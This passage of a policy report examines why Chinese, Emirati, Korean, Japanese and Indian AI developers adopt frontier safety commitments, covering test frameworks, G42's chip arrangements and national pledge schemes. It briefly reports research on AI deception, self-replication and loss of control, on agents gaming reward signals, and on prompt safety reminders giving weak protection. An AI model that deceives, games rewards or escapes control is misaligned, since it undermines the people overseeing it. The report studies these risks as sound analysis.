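The 2026 edition also tested remedies. One training method cut the opinion shifts caused by persuasive models by up to 62 per cent without harming general abilities. Liu and colleagues had less success with agents that learn from their own experience, because safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. That finding is more useful to other developers than another favourable score, because it shows that a popular and easy safeguard works badly.

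The clean cybersecurity result from 2025 is now out of date. Concordia AI runs a separate platform that tracks risks in frontier models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk scores rose over one year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. By August 2026, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform uses its own scale, so these models did not necessarily cross the laboratory's red lines.

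### The laboratory's own models

The laboratory develops its own models, but neither edition includes any of them. At the same 2025 conference, it presented one of these models, SafeWork-R1, which it had trained with safety-oriented methods to reason about text and images.

There are innocent explanations for the omission. The laboratory may test its own models separately, or it may have chosen the ones that most people use. It would also have an obvious conflict of interest if it graded itself alongside its competitors. But the omission limits what the reports can show about motive. The Seoul signatories promised to judge their own products, whereas the laboratory has judged other developers' products. It has no power to withhold those, so its critical results would not require it to give up a release.

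### Concern, state backing and standing

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, was calling for more safety work before the Chinese pledge existed. In July 2024 he told a Shanghai conference that only 1 per cent of investment went to AI security or safety, and that safety lagged far behind talent, commercial motivation and computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). At the same conference he proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in step with capability, and suggested setting red and yellow lines. The laboratory's 2025 framework put this idea into practice. His early calls are consistent with concern about safety, but they came two months after the Seoul commitments, and his laboratory might receive some of any additional safety funding.

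Testing eighteen models for seven risks takes far more work than signing a pledge, and the laboratory repeated much of it seven months later, so ease is a poor explanation for its safety commitments. But safety research is part of what the laboratory produces. An institute that finds a dangerous ability in somebody else's model gains a publication and perhaps a stronger case for its next grant, whereas a company that finds one in its own model may lose sales. Effort is usually a sign of sincerity, but it is a less reliable one here because the state pays for the work and the laboratory gets the credit.

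The state has shown interest in the laboratory's safety work. At the July 2025 conference, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, praised the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. The second version of the framework is dated the same month that Xi Jinping gave the conference's keynote address. DigiChina's *Forum* describes that event as a crucial venue for Beijing to promote an alternative model of AI development. Zhou also chairs a working group on AI safety whose vice-chairs come from official bodies, including CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Because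 the laboratory develops tests, it has a professional as well as a diplomatic interest in such recognition.

State backing explains the framework's timing and funding better than its choice of subjects. CAICT ranks loss of control as only a medium-low priority, yet three of the laboratory's seven areas (deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research) concern it. An institute that only wanted to please officials could have limited itself to data leaks and harmful content.

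However, those three subjects are also the ones that impress foreign safety researchers. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the risks the laboratory studies and the methods it uses as converging with American and British work. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software. Zhou writes on his Tsinghua University web page that international AI safety institutions have adopted the 2025 report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), but he doesn't name any. He also sits on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international research agenda (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Wanting the respect of such people could lead to much the same research as real worry about AI. The two motives are also hard to separate within one person, since scientists often want recognition for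 work they think is important.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise devoted to AI safety, co-wrote both versions of the framework, and its technical staff contributed to the 2025 tests. One of its stated aims is to prepare the world for catastrophic risks, so some of the concern in these documents may be its own rather than the laboratory's. Much of the English-language reporting on the laboratory's safety work also comes from Concordia AI's newsletter, which is well informed but not independent, because Concordia AI took part in some of that work.

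Real concern among some of the laboratory's researchers is still the most plausible reason for the range of risks they chose, though the officials who support them may not share it. AI Frontiers calls the framework and tests a significant step forward but warns against treating such progress as proof of great concern in China, where safety work remains much less mature than in the United States. Researchers at a Beijing safety institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also published a set of frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026).

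### What people at Chinese companies say

A few executives at commercial developers have expressed similar fears. In July 2025 Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun, signed a statement by Chinese and foreign experts warning that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. It called for safety assurances from developers and verifiable global red lines. Research scientists from the laboratory also signed it. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has gone further by endorsing a ban on superintelligence. StepFun is on neither the Seoul list nor the domestic one. Its co-founder's worry, like DeepSeek's reported testing, shows that the lists leave out some of the people who take severe risks seriously.

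Other company statements are more guarded. Zhang Wang, a vice-president of SenseTime and chairman of its AI ethics committee, argued in 2024 that governance should adapt to innovation and stop it in time from going the wrong way. This could equally reflect fear of catastrophe or fear of a faulty product. At the July 2025 conference, an academic, Zheng Nanning, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control, and CAICT's president warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. Academics and officials can say such things more freely than executives, who have customers to reassure, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it is indifferent to these risks.

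Company conduct has recently begun to change. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents gaming their reward signals, and limits on cyberattacks at Kimi, the model line of the start-up Moonshot. The companies may have acted out of concern, or they may have been following China's AI regulator, since September's briefings had covered a new official safety framework and the regulator's warning about loss of control. At the July 2026 conference, Sixth Tone found that many Chinese AI companies seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with developing the most powerful models.

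The laboratory's concern is therefore poor evidence of what companies believe, because a company has to give up revenue to act on the same worry. But the laboratory's work makes some of their excuses less convincing, because a developer that says it lacks the expertise to test for severe risks can now use a published method. The 2026 edition includes tests of models from Zhipu and MiniMax, which have not yet delivered the frameworks they promised under the Seoul commitments.

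Zhipu has gone furthest in taking up the laboratory's approach. In November 2026, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI adapted the framework to open-weight models, recommending stricter limits than for closed models. They say a developer should judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-funded group could make from it, rather than by how the original behaves. The developer should release a model in the yellow zone in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a model in the red zone. The document cites Zhipu's delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of the staged approach.

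These recommendations could hurt Zhipu's business, which depends on open releases, so its participation is some evidence of concern. Other parts suit the company. Tse and colleagues ask for only light measures when a model is well below the frontier, and they leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They also prefer to judge all the factors together, including how well society could withstand the harm, rather than test each one separately. That is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a developer has crossed a line. Nothing in the document commits Zhipu to following it. The company could show that it intends to by publishing, before it releases the weights of its next flagship model, which zone the model falls into.

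## G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute: commitments alongside access to American chips

G42 is the best available test of whether developers make safety promises to obtain American technology. G42, an Abu Dhabi company backed by a government friendly to the US, had a realistic chance of approval to buy American chips, whereas the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List even though Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. Between 2023 and 2026, G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, accepted a contract with penalties, signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework. Over the same period, the US government went from licensing chips for one Microsoft-run site to letting G42 buy them without a licence.

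| Date | What G42 or its government did | What the Americans did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | G42 gave up its stakes in three Chinese technology companies | |
| April 2024 | G42 signed an assurance agreement with Microsoft | Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion |
| May 2024 | G42 signed the Seoul commitments | |
| Late 2024 | | Officials reportedly licensed Nvidia chips for a data centre that Microsoft operates |
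| January 2025 | | The Commerce Department announced caps on chip exports to the UAE and dozens of other countries |
| February 2025 | G42 published its safety framework | |
| May 2025 | The UAE agreed an AI partnership with the US | The Commerce Department said it would not enforce the caps |
| October 2025 | G42 published a transparency report | |
| November 2025 | | The White House authorised chip exports to G42 itself |
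| February 2026 | G42 announced a project to track its American chips | A senior official praised the project to Congress |
| July 2026 | | The Commerce Department exempted G42 from chip licences for 270 days |
| November 2026 | The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration | The Commerce Department restricted data centres that serve Chinese companies |

Only part of the sequence was a trade. American officials and Microsoft wanted assurance that Chinese companies could not use the chips or get hold of the models running on them, and G42 made expensive changes to provide it. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer promises to limit the dangerous abilities of its own models, but no known licence or contract required G42 to do that.

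### Breaking with Chinese suppliers

American security officials had criticised G42's links to companies that worked with China's military. G42 had also reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm involved in covert surveillance of journalists and activists. Much of what outsiders know about G42's response to this criticism comes from *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS and written by American scholars who visited the country in late 2024. The Emirati embassy arranged some of their meetings, but the scholars did not simply accept what they heard.

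In November 2023, G42 gave up its investments in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor. It then removed Huawei and other Chinese equipment from its data centres, and a representative valued the scrapped hardware at $1.7–2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched some of the removal.

G42 has been unusually open about why it made the break. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not do much more with Chinese partners if it wanted to keep its American ones. Emirati officials told the CSIS visitors that separation from China in AI was a critical condition for working with the United States.

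Scrapping the hardware was what CSET's brief on signalling calls a sunk cost, and a company that only wanted good publicity would not have done it. But G42 gave up less than the sum suggests, because much of the equipment had already lost a good deal of its value, as another G42 representative admitted. The reward was also very large. G42 and its data-centre company, Khazna, were building three sites for Microsoft with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A company with no interest in AI safety would have accepted the same bargain, so although the break is strong evidence that G42 wanted American chips, it is no evidence that G42 worried about dangerous models.

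The break with China may also have been incomplete. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, oversees Lunate and chairs G42. CSIS considers the transfer closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40 per cent of Khazna in 2021, has continued to work with Huawei. G42 may have thoroughly changed its suppliers while the state that backs it kept its ties to China.

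### A contract with penalties

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The companies had developed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" to govern security and responsible AI, in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42 requires each company to give security assurances to its own government, according to *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a May 2024 Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today. G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese companies train AI models with it. CSIS cites reporting that G42 is also barred from using the chips or services for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments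 or with armed forces. Contractors for the US Defense Department reportedly test the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit.

If G42 breaks these terms, Microsoft can impose a financial penalty and enforce it through arbitration in London. It does not have to rely on the courts of the UAE, whose national security adviser chairs G42. Microsoft said it could seize assets in many countries if G42 was found to have violated the agreement.

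G42's agreement with Microsoft gives Microsoft the right to punish a breach and a seat on G42's board, where it could learn of one. Nobody has comparable powers under the Seoul commitments.

Microsoft may be reluctant to use that right, though. It owns part of G42, so a heavy penalty would reduce the value of its investment, and it needs G42's cooperation to run its data centres in the region. Microsoft would have more reason to act over a serious leak to China, because the Commerce Department could then refuse both companies further chips. The risk of losing the next shipment probably gives G42 at least as strong a reason to comply as the risk of arbitration.

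Microsoft and G42 did not publish their agreement or its safeguards, so customers and researchers cannot compare G42's conduct with the contract, which Microsoft can enforce. They can compare it with the Seoul text, but nobody enforces that text. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing on the agreement.

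### Guarding chips and limiting models

People use the word "safety" for both halves of G42's promises, and the two are related. American officials worry about who gets hold of advanced models partly because such models might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Guarding the chips and the model weights keeps that ability away from unauthorized people. It does not prevent misuse by authorized users or require the developer to find out whether the model has the ability, so a developer could fully secure a very dangerous model and still sell access to it.

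Weight security is part of both export control and the Seoul commitments, which list it among the safeguards that can keep a model below a risk threshold. Export control has no equivalent to the Seoul text's testing, thresholds or promise to stop.

The known conditions on G42's chips concern the first kind of safety. G42 showed the CSIS visitors documents describing its licence requirements: restrictions on dealing with listed entities, inspections, record-keeping, security monitoring and a duty to report violations to the Commerce Department. It said it had voluntarily added more than 100 security controls from an American government standard, along with stricter checks on customers, especially those that train frontier models. The customer checks come closest to the concerns of the Seoul commitments, but they are meant to establish who the customer is. None of the listed conditions requires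 G42 to test a model for help with biological weapons or to withhold one that failed.

The agreement with Microsoft could contain such a duty, because Microsoft's announcement mentions the "responsible development and deployment of AI" and a commitment to obey laws on responsible AI. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover dangerous capabilities, but companies also commonly use it to mean fairness and privacy. The commitment to obey the law required little in 2024, when few laws on responsible AI existed.

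American officials had the leverage to ask for more. CSIS suggests that licence conditions could have secured commitments on responsible development as well as on cybersecurity. But officials probably did not make a safety framework a condition of the first licences, because they reportedly approved those in late 2024, before G42 had published one. G42's signature in Seoul might still have helped its application a little, but American officials already had what they had pressed for.

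The security measures were a burden for G42. One of its executives told the CSIS visitors that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that customers were leaving for companies with looser controls. He wanted Washington to impose the same requirements worldwide. One would expect this from a company that complies to get chips, because it gains nothing from having stricter rules than its competitors. Nobody at G42 seems to have complained about the cost of the Seoul commitments.

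### The framework of February 2025

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), which carries the state news agency's report, presents the framework as reinforcing G42's commitment to the Seoul pledge and to the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park.

An American rule may also explain the timing. On 13 January the Commerce Department had announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the computing power that "middle-tier" countries, including the UAE, could import. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a company from one of these countries could get much more by qualifying as a trusted operator. To qualify, it had to review its compliance programme and its business with countries under American arms embargoes.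 The rule also controlled exports of advanced model weights, so a document with many promises to protect weights might have made a good impression.

The Paris deadline explains the date of G42's framework better than the American announcement does. G42 says that after the Seoul summit its staff worked on the framework with METR and with SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. G42 is unlikely to have produced it in the three and a half weeks after the American announcement.

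G42 summarises the framework on its website. It tracks two dangerous abilities, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger protection on two separate scales:

| Level | Safeguards on use of the model | Security of weights and data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk; G42 may release the model openly |
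| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of odd behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing and release in stages | Encryption, with several people needed to approve access |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

The two scales roughly match the two kinds of safety. An official worried about theft would care only about the right-hand column, but G42 developed the left-hand one just as fully. METR also found that the framework includes conditions for halting development, which a company writing only for export officials could have left out. This is the best evidence that the framework had purposes beyond chip licences.

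METR's finding that the framework contains all nine elements on METR's list deserves some caution, though, because METR had helped G42 write it. That help also makes the framework's completeness weak evidence of what G42's own managers cared about, although they did choose demanding advisers and accept a halt clause.

A governance board was to oversee compliance and respond to incidents. G42 named four of its own employees to lead the board: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. To balance this, the company promised internal audits, a yearly outside review, and a transparency report with "key safety insights and risk assessments".

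### What G42 has published since

G42 published the report it had promised, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), in October, eight months after the framework. It intends to update the report every year. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments has published anything as detailed about how it organises safety work.

Most of the report is about organisation. A committee for frontier models and sensitive uses now does the job that G42 had given to the board. A second committee reviews other AI systems and can halt a project in extreme cases. A project does not go ahead if neither its developers nor the safety team can reduce its risk enough. G42 also says that 92 per cent of its full-time employees have completed basic training in AI risks. Some of the structure was still new. The executive council at the top had terms of reference and was "ready to actively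 engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much.

The chapters on testing contain no results for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the two dangers with thresholds. G42 describes its red-teaming in general terms and says that new tests of how models respond to misinformation and security-related prompts are still in development. It also describes the framework as having a threshold for autonomous decision-making, although the website lists autonomy only as a possible addition. G42 may have since extended the framework, or its staff may have described it loosely.

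G42 describes two public leaderboards. MEDIC compares language models on clinical work, including medical reasoning, ethics and safety. AraGen scores Arabic-language answers on six qualities, including correctness and harmlessness. Both are useful to Arabic speakers and hospitals, whom American and Chinese developers may neglect. But they measure how well a model serves its users, so a model could rank first on both and still be good at designing a pathogen.

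The results may be missing for the innocent reason that G42's models never came near a threshold. G42 is mainly a cloud and data-centre business, and Jais, its best-known language model, specialises in Arabic and does not compete with the leading American models. But G42 could then easily have published the tests that showed this, or at least said that it had run them. The larger risk on G42's premises will come from other developers' models. Its projects include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI, according to G42 (2025). OpenAI decides what those models can do, and G42 mostly guards the building and the machines.

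In October 2025, G42 still described outside audits as something it would do in the future. Its first yearly review was due by February 2026 and its second transparency report in October 2026. It is unclear whether G42 met either date, so there is little evidence of follow-through after the first report. G42 has done more than most non-Western signatories by publishing both documents, but it has not shown outsiders that it applied a threshold to a model.

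### Pax Silica and the chip rules of 2026

In late February 2026, G42 announced plans to build an "assurance compute framework" for its American chips, separate from the 2025 safety framework. The system would continuously verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether each use is authorised. It would also use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does, and give regulators a way to follow up. The announcement does not address what models trained on the chips might be able to do.

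The project follows from the UAE's membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The UAE joined soon after other governments signed the group's founding declaration in December 2025. The day after G42's announcement, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, told a congressional committee that the project was significant as a pilot (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). G42 had not yet carried out the promise he was praising, and no American official is known to have praised its biological-weapons threshold.

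Five months later, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that usually consists of close American allies. According to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, the department said the UAE had helped the United States against Iran, was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the American economy. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that the department also cited Emirati commitments to prevent the diversion and misuse of sensitive American technology. Chip security was therefore one reason for the decision, but so were military and commercial ties that no AI developer could have created by signing a pledge.

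G42 attributed the decision to years of constructive engagement with successive American administrations and to significant work by the UAE and industry. This fairly describes the chip security programme, though G42 also had strong reason to flatter both governments.

The approval allowed G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, to receive advanced chips without a licence for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. To continue doing so after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to the Commerce Department, which will consider their ability to comply and their compliance record. The department can therefore refuse to renew an approval if G42 becomes careless. This gives the company a continuing reason to guard the chips, but the published terms give it no similar reason to run dangerous-capability tests.

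The two American measures of November 2026 continued in the same direction. On 15 November, the UAE and eight other countries joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration. VOA (2026) reports that it covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and that the signatories will work together to stop theft and smuggling. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that they also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience. That group could in principle discuss dangerous models. For now, the declaration focuses on keeping technology and infrastructure out of hostile hands. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes Pax Silica as a non-binding political declaration.

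The new chip rule, by contrast, has the force of law. From 19 November, an exporter anywhere needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of remote computing power. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain this, officials will presume that the exporter knew about the Chinese users, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Much like the July rule, the new rule also requires a licence for chips bound for the UAE, with an exception for pre-approved companies.

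Two and a half years earlier, G42 had accepted a similar duty in a private agreement, under which it would check its customers and keep Chinese companies from training models on Microsoft's technology. Brad Smith predicted at the time that a broader export-control system would eventually apply to everyone. G42's competitors abroad now also have to know who their customers are, which is part of what the G42 executive who complained about compliance costs wanted.

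The same rule formally abolished the export control on model weights that the Commerce Department had announced in January 2025, while making it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power. If G42 wrote its framework to satisfy American export law, the part about protecting weights now serves less purpose. If G42 keeps applying those security levels to its own models, that would suggest it has other reasons for them, though Microsoft or OpenAI may insist on similar protection for theirs.

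### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute and Abu Dhabi's other signatory in Seoul, had no agreement like Microsoft's with G42. It therefore had less reason than G42 to sign for the sake of American chips, yet it signed on the same day. This suggests that diplomacy or the ease of signing may better explain the Emirati signatures. The UAE had joined the ministerial statement in Seoul, and having two Emirati organisations on the company list supported its claim to be a serious AI power.

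G42 published its safety framework on time, but METR lists none from the Technology Innovation Institute. The Institute may have tested its models or written internal rules without announcing it.

An obvious explanation is that G42's American partnership led it to meet the Paris deadline. G42 had an American company on its board, American officials examining it and tens of billions of dollars in projects that depended on its reputation. Missing the deadline would have been embarrassing, even if nobody had made the framework a condition of anything. G42 also had better access to expertise, since Microsoft has its own frontier framework and had signed the Seoul commitments. If this explanation is right, export controls influenced G42 indirectly, by giving it a reason to look trustworthy in general.

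But the two organisations differ in other ways that could explain the same result. G42 sells computing and AI services to banks, hospitals and governments, and hopes to bring Microsoft's technology to countries such as Kenya with Microsoft's help. Those customers want reassurance, so G42 may have adopted its framework simply to help sell its services. The Institute releases its language models openly and has fewer customers to reassure. A framework like G42's also suits an open developer less well, because most of its safeguards would not apply to downloaded copies.

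The Institute was also subject to some American controls, because the licensing rules applied to chips bound for anyone in the UAE. To train a large model, it would have needed approval or a foreign cloud provider. Under the July 2026 rule, Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned corporations and bodies that depend on government grants cannot. If the Commerce Department counts the Institute as an agency, the Institute now has better access than G42, with no expiry date, even though it has apparently not published a framework. That would be further evidence that Washington does not reward publishing one.

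With only two organisations to compare, we cannot separate the effect of the Microsoft deal from that of G42's business. Real concern about risk is even harder to detect in either case. A foreign official told the CSIS visitors that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to match humans at any job in the near future and regards this as an economic and security revolution. That belief could lead someone to fear powerful AI, or just as easily to want to own as much of it as possible. G42 told the same visitors that it hoped to build 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft covered.

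## South Korea, Japan and India: pledges launched by the developers' own governments

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed a pledge that two foreign governments had announced. Developers in South Korea, Japan and India have signed pledges or filed safety reports under schemes that their own governments started. If they did so mainly to support the host government, we would expect domestic companies to make up an unusually large share of the participants, the promises to match that government's priorities, and the companies to lose interest after the event.

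The evidence supports the first two predictions fairly well, but not the third. Most of the Japanese companies that reported on their safety work reported again the following year, and Naver set up a dedicated AI safety department two years after signing the Seoul commitments. However, Naver has also dropped the parts of its safety framework that dealt with catastrophe, a weakening that a count of published documents would not show.

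### Who took part

On 22 May 2024, the day after companies signed the Seoul commitments, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge together with the companies behind it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, similarly announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026, at the summit that followed the one in Paris.

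Japan took a slower route, starting the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) as chair of the G7 in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report how they follow it by answering a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

| Pledge or scheme | Home country | Home participants | All participants | Home share |
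|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | South Korea | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge, May 2024 | South Korea | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Hiroshima reports, 2025 | Japan | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| Hiroshima reports, 2026 (to 30 November) | Japan | 8 | 35 | 23% |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | India | 4 | 11 | 36% |

The Business Pledge figures come from the annex in "The World and Japan" Database (2024), an archive of diplomatic documents, and the Hiroshima figures come from a count of the OECD's public list. The fullest list of New Delhi signatories is in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere, and using its list would raise the Indian share to 44 per cent.

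Two companies out of sixteen is a reasonable number for South Korea, because the Seoul commitments were for developers at the frontier and South Korea's were probably some way behind it. Finejin's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark* reports that in December 2025 the leading models from Google and OpenAI each scored 73 points on a global index, while the best Korean model scored 45. LG AI Research's model scored 43, about the same as Naver's, so ability doesn't explain why Naver signed the stricter Seoul commitments while LG signed only the Business Pledge, as did Kakao and the telecoms companies KT and SK Telecom. The organisers may not have invited LG, or LG may have been unwilling to promise a safety framework.

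Home companies would probably be over-represented even if none wanted to please a minister, because they hear more about a scheme that starts in their own capital. The Hiroshima reports allow a better test, since the G7 presidency changes country each year while the scheme continues. No French organisation filed in 2025. In May 2026, under the French presidency, the OECD launched a simpler questionnaire in Paris, and ten French organisations filed that year, more than from any other country. Some of the increase must be due to the redesign, which OECD (2026) describes as aimed at small and medium-sized companies.

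Italy is a counterexample. It held the G7 presidency in 2024, when the group developed the reporting scheme, and two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, helped design it. No Italian organisation has filed a report.

Recruiting companies may therefore matter more than hosting. On the day the scheme opened, Japan's communications ministry published *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), which named seven Japanese companies that intended to take part. All seven had filed by late April. If a company backs out after a ministry has announced its participation, it embarrasses the ministry as well as itself.

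Naver and Samsung, South Korea's two Seoul signatories, joined the pledge their own government co-hosted but have not filed under the scheme that began in Japan. That scheme is open to anyone, and Naver has said it wants to work closely with the OECD on AI safety. The only Korean filers are a small company called By My Side Labs and Fayston Preparatory School. No Japanese company signed the Seoul pledge either, though this is weaker evidence because the organisers may not have asked any.

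### What the companies said about their reasons

The Hiroshima scheme is also a rare case where there is direct testimony about motives. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at eleven of the first nineteen organisations to file. These were all seven Japanese companies that the ministry had named and four American companies. Most of the interviewees had written their company's report.

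The companies named five audiences for the report. Some wanted recognition from international bodies, and others wanted to earn regulators' trust and influence future rules. Companies that sell to other businesses used the report to answer clients' questions about risk. Others wrote for the public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also found writing the report useful internally, because departments had to agree on what the company actually did about AI safety.

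These answers mostly support the legitimacy explanation, and they also suggest an interest in domestic law. Japan's parliament was debating an AI bill at the time and passed it on 28 May 2025. No company is reported to have filed because a ministry asked, but employees would have little reason to volunteer that. Fear of dangerous models is also missing from the list. This isn't strong evidence that the companies lacked such fears, because the paper's sample questions cover how much companies should disclose about their systems' risks, but not whether those risks were a reason to file. The published findings are also anonymous and do not separate Japanese answers from American ones.

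Filing a report took more work than signing a pledge. Some companies could reuse public information, but others had to collect new data, and several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate their departments. One report was about 10 pages long and another about 60. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. A company that wants credit for being open might reasonably object to a crude ranking, but so might one that doesn't want its answers compared with a competitor's.

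### What the hosts asked for

The two New Delhi commitments follow their host's priorities most closely. Companies promised that by the next summit they would publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages, cultures and local settings. India's technology ministry wanted the usage data as evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Neither commitment involves a risk threshold, a test for dangerous abilities or a decision to withhold a model.

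Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) nevertheless calls them "a pair of safety commitments". That arguably fits the second, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) note that a health test translated from English may omit questions Indian patients would ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. They welcome the commitment but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and a company could keep its promise by running a weak test.

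The pledge's content suited the participants as well as the government. Sarvam, one of the four Indian signatories, used the summit to launch a model that supports 22 Indian languages, so it should do well in multilingual tests. The government was also planning to buy 20,000 advanced chips to expand India's computing capacity, which gave Indian developers a reason to stay on good terms with it. The foreign signatories had an interest in India's large market. Google was promoting a $15 billion AI hub there, and Anthropic had opened its first Indian office. These Western companies were using the pledge to gain legitimacy in a non-Western country.

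The host was not necessarily responsible for all of the change in subject. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a gradual shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023, through Seoul and Paris, to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. Governments in general may have lost interest in catastrophic risk over those years, and if so, another host might have chosen similar promises.

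South Korea's government launched two pledges in the same week. The Seoul commitments, which address severe risk, followed the Anglo-American template, so the Business Pledge was the more Korean of the two. Its signatories promise AI services that make daily life more convenient, particularly for socially vulnerable people, and products that suit local cultures. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, named safety, innovation and inclusion as the summit's themes and called safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market". Three times as many Korean companies signed the Business Pledge, which reflected these priorities, as signed the Seoul commitments.

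The Hiroshima questionnaire is the least distinctive of the three countries' schemes. The whole G7 endorsed the code of conduct behind it, and American and European companies helped to design the questions alongside NEC and NTT. Companies describe their practices by answering 39 questions in seven areas, from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them.

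### Naver's first framework

Naver published its safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing in Seoul and nearly eight months before the Paris deadline. It had probably begun the work earlier, since in April 2024 it held a contest in which participants tried to get language models to give harmful answers. This fits the prediction that a company that is really concerned about safety starts testing before anyone asks it to, although the contest mostly covered subjects such as bias, disinformation and illegal content.

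Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) is more ambitious. It covers two risks: loss of control, which it defines as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons.

To address the risk of losing control of AI, Naver divides systems into three levels. "Hyperscale" systems have no review cycle. "Frontier" systems, which have the highest abilities available now or in the next few years, get a review every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. Naver can estimate performance from the amount of computing power used in training. It has put off setting rules for "future AI" until such systems exist.

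For misuse, Naver considers whether a system has a general or a special purpose and how much it needs guardrails:

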